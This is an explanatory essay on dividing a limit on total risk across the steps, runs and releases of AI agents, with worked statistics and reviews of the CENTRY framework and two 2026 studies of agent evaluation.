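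OpenAI does define severity clearly enough to count events. Its definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If a report gave the probability of such an incident per year of use, readers could add or compound it. However, a per-incident threshold can miss harm that builds up, since 100 incidents with ten deaths each would kill 1,000 people without any of them exceeding 50 deaths.

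OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. Publishing those conditions with each estimate would let readers know which uses the estimate covers and when to stop applying it.

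## How can a limit on total risk be divided among steps, runs and releases?

A limit on total risk can be divided equally among the steps. For example, a 1% limit over a run of 1,000 steps allows 0.001% per step. If every step stays within its share, the total stays within the limit by the union bound, whether or not the steps are independent. Showing that a step meets such a small share is much harder than calculating the share. By the rule of three, confirming 0.001% takes about 300,000 independent tests with no failures.

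If the steps are independent, the compounding formula allows slightly more. Setting 1 − (1 − p)^n equal to the limit L and solving for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − L)^(1/n).

For a 1% limit over 1,000 steps, the compounding formula gives a maximum failure rate of 0.001005% per step, only half a percent larger than the 0.001% from dividing the limit by the number of steps. The difference is large only for limits that few people would accept, such as 50%, where division gives 0.05% per step and the formula gives 0.069%.

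Dividing a limit on total risk among steps can be far too strict when failures share a cause. If 1,000 steps always failed together or not at all, each could have a 1% failure rate without exceeding a 1% limit on total risk. A developer would need good evidence of that shared cause before allowing higher failure rates per step.

The same division works across releases and runs, but the shares soon become tiny. Suppose a company accepts a 1% chance per year of a failure that must not happen even once. It plans four releases, each with 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps. The share is 0.25% per release, one in 4 million per run and one in 4 billion per step. Confirming that the failure rate per run is within its share would take 12 million runs without a failure, which is 300 times the 40,000 runs the company plans for the year.

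Testing steps instead of whole runs doesn't save work. Confirming a 1% limit on a 1,000-step run takes about 300 clean runs, or 300,000 steps, which is the same number of steps needed to confirm a limit of 0.001% per step. Whole runs also give better evidence, because only the runs have to be independent, not the steps within them, and because a whole run can reveal harm that arises from a series of individually acceptable steps. Dividing the limit is more useful for design than for testing, since it shows which parts of a system need controls stronger than tests can confirm.

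### Dividing by source of risk as well as by step

*CENTRY*, the proposal for a running risk budget, divides its limit in two directions. It attributes an AI system's risk to three sources (datasets, hardware, and models or algorithms) and gives each source a budget of expected harm. A monitoring program estimates the probability that each source will exceed its budget at each of the next T steps. That makes 3T probabilities. To keep the chance of any excess at or below δ, equal division gives each of them a share of

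δ/(3T).

The proof uses the union bound, so the sources and steps need not be independent. With δ = 1% and T = 1,000, each share is one in 300,000.

This δ limits the chance that at least one source exceeds its budget, not the chance of harm. A system can stay within all three budgets and still cause an accident, because each budget allows some expected harm.

The guarantee also needs very accurate estimates. The program must never understate a true probability by more than a known error ε, and each estimate plus ε must fit within its share. So ε can be at most δ/(3T). If ε were 0.1%, a 1% limit could cover only three steps. Unequal shares would not help, because each of the 3T shares must be at least ε and together they must add up to no more than δ. The guarantee also assumes that the program can always find an intervention that brings its estimates low enough.

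The paper reports no experiments and acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the framework experimentally. It works through one example with invented numbers, in which an assistant for clinicians gives a confident, unsourced answer about combining two medicines. The monitoring program traces the problem to the data, switches off an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree. The method of dividing the limit is sound, but there is no evidence that anyone can estimate the probabilities to within a few parts in a million.

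### Larger shares for the steps that need them

*CENTRY* describes equal shares as "easy to implement" but not necessarily efficient, and allows shares to differ by source and by step. Unequal shares can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of deleting the wrong file, and the agent has permission to delete at only ten of its 1,000 steps. The other 990 steps need no share, so each of the ten can have 0.1% instead of 0.001%. Confirming the higher rate takes about 3,000 deletion tests without a failure, instead of 300,000. If each of the other steps still had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a deletion, together they would use up 0.099% of the 1% limit, leaving about 0.09% for each of the ten.

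Shares can also reflect the cost of testing. Confirming a failure rate p takes about 3/p tests, so testing step i costs 3cᵢ/p, where p is the step's share and cᵢ is the cost of one test. Raising the share slightly saves 3cᵢ/p² per unit of share. In the cheapest division, this saving is the same for every step, since otherwise moving share from one step to another would lower the total cost. Each share is therefore proportional to the square root of cᵢ.

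For example, suppose ten different steps share a 1% limit. Tests of nine steps cost $1 each, while tests of the tenth need an expert and cost $100 each. Equal shares of 0.1% require 3,000 tests of each step, at a total cost of $327,000. The square-root rule gives the tenth step ten times the share of each other step, which cuts the total to about $108,000. Either plan gives 95% confidence in each step separately. To be 95% confident in all ten together, the tester also has to divide the 5% chance of error among the steps, which raises the number of tests by about three-quarters.

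A controller can choose each step's share during the run, based on what has happened so far. Each step's hazard must stay within its share, and the shares must never add up to more than the limit. The share of a step that passes safely can't be reused, because the run has already taken that risk. But if a run finishes early, later runs can use the shares of the steps it never took.

A risk limit can't be divided equally among the steps of an agent that runs indefinitely, but shrinking shares can work. If the total limit is L and step t receives L/(t(t + 1)), the shares never add up to more than L. The first step gets half the limit, but with a 1% limit the thousandth gets about one in 100 million. In practice, someone would have to stop the agent at intervals and decide whether to accept more risk.

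### What should an evaluation report?

Readers need measurements in the same unit as the limit to compare an agent with it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends reporting results both per step and per run. It measures the rate of hard policy violations per step, and its main safety measure per run is the share of runs that end in unacceptable harm.

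Both numbers are useful, but they differ in severity as well as in unit. From these two numbers alone, a reader can't tell how many runs contained a violation of any kind, or whether violations were concentrated in a few runs. A report therefore also needs the share of runs with at least one violation. That share is also harder to lower artificially. If an agent takes twice as many steps to do the same job, and all the extra steps are harmless, its violation rate per step halves but the share of runs with a violation stays the same.

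Qi and colleagues' rule of thumb for high-stakes releases is that a system should cause catastrophic harm in fewer than 0.1% of runs on a set of high-risk scenarios and commit almost no hard violations. Confirming the 0.1% limit takes about 3,000 runs without catastrophic harm. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 runs on such scenarios would cause ten catastrophes on average, so this per-run limit can't replace a limit on total risk. Ordinary use may be safer than these scenarios, but a developer has to show by how much.

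The survey also suggests plotting the violation rate against the length of the run, and mentions the time to a violation as a practical measure for long tasks. The step of the first violation is especially useful because it gives the hazard directly:

hazard at step t = first violations at step t / runs that reach step t without one.

Runs that finish safely count in the denominator of the failure rate until they end. Leaving them out of an average time to violation would make it look as if the agent always failed eventually.

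### Consistency and severity

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of how consistent, robust, predictable and safe an agent is. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from early-2024 models such as GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

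Each agent attempted every task five times. If p is its success rate on a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when it always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The researchers average this over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04. Both have a 60% success rate, but over five attempts at one randomly chosen task, the chance of at least one failure is 40% for the first agent and 92% for the second.

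Five attempts are too few to measure this well. The second agent would score about 0.23 on average in such a test, because chance makes its results on each task look more uniform than they are.

Overall reliability, an average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over two years of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Consistency stayed low for all models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. But recent leading models broke rules much less often in the airline tasks, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. These results come from two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and a language model judged whether rules were broken.

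The safety results also come from very few tasks. If a model had no violations in five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks, the 95% upper limit on its violation rate would still be 2.3% per run, assuming the 130 runs were independent. If repeated runs of a task always gave the same result, the limit would be 11%.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Their separate safety score has a similar weakness. It is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks and an agent with severe violations in 1% both score 0.99. The researchers also publish the rate and the severity separately, and for the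 airline tasks they chart the average number of violations at each severity level, which would distinguish two such agents. Another option is a tail measure, such as the average loss in the worst 1% of runs, but in a test of 400 runs that average would be based on only four runs.

### A report entry that allows a total

Suppose a company tests an email agent on 80 tasks, five times each. This entry would let a reader calculate several different totals:

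| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | model version, tools, permissions and safeguards |
| Failure | a message or file goes to someone the task did not authorise |
| Exposure | 80 tasks, drawn at random from March traffic; 5 runs of each; 50 steps per run |
| Violations | 24 in total, in 12 runs of 4 tasks (3 of the 5 runs in each) |
| First violations | all between steps 26 and 50 |
| Severe violations | none |
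| Detection | reviewers found 18 of 20 planted violations |
| Intended use | ten tasks per customer per month |

The violation rate per step is 24/20,000, or 0.12%. Compounding it over 50 steps would predict violations in 5.8% of runs, nearly twice the 3.0% that the test found. The other items allow better calculations:

| Total | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violations in 1,000 runs | 1,000 × 24/400 | 60 |
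| Chance of any violation in one run | 12/400 | 3.0% |
| The same for ten different tasks | 1 − 0.97^10 | 26% |
| The same for one task, ten times | 4/80 × (1 − 0.4^10) | 5.0% |
| The same for one run of 100 steps | 1 − 0.97^3 | 8.7% |

The fourth result assumes that the 76 tasks without violations are completely safe, which five runs of each can't establish. The last result uses the timing of the first violations. None came in the first 25 steps, and 3% of runs had one in the next 25. If that later hazard persists, a 100-step run has three 25-step periods at the higher risk. A constant hazard would give 5.9%. If reviewers miss one real violation in ten, the expected number in 1,000 runs is 67 instead of 60.

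These totals are also uncertain. Because the violations fell in only four tasks, the 400 runs in the entry give about as much information as 136 independent ones. The 95% interval for the share of runs with a violation is roughly 0.8% to 7.4%, so the risk over a customer's ten tasks could be anywhere from 8% to 54%.

The upper limit on the rate of severe violations is 0.75% per run if all 400 runs were independent, and 3.7% if only the 80 tasks were independent. A company that wanted at most a 1% chance of a severe violation over ten tasks would have to show that the rate is at most 0.1% per task, which takes about 3,000 different tasks with no severe violations.

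### Does a single total give false precision?

Rabanser and colleagues explain why engineers' usual definition of reliability, the probability of working without failure for a stated time under stated conditions, doesn't yet suit AI agents. The definition requires a clear idea of what counts as failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. But an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way, receive requests that nobody foresaw, and work with software that keeps changing. A single figure such as "26% per month" would hide these problems, and readers might compare it with a figure for another agent that did quite different work.

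This is a good argument against publishing a total alone, or any total for uses that nobody can describe, but a much weaker one against publishing a range for a stated use. Rabanser and colleagues themselves want measurement to continue while definitions are improved, and point out that software engineers counted defects before they had formal models of reliability.

The range of 8% to 54% is wide, yet it covers only the uncertainty from a small test, not a change in customers' requests or an update to the agent. The company could still compare it with what happens. If 70 of the first 100 customers had a violation within their ten tasks, the range would be wrong, and the entry would show which assumptions to check: the mix of tasks, the length of the runs, the detection rate or the independence of the tasks. A rating of "low" can't be checked this way because it isn't tied to a number of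 violations.
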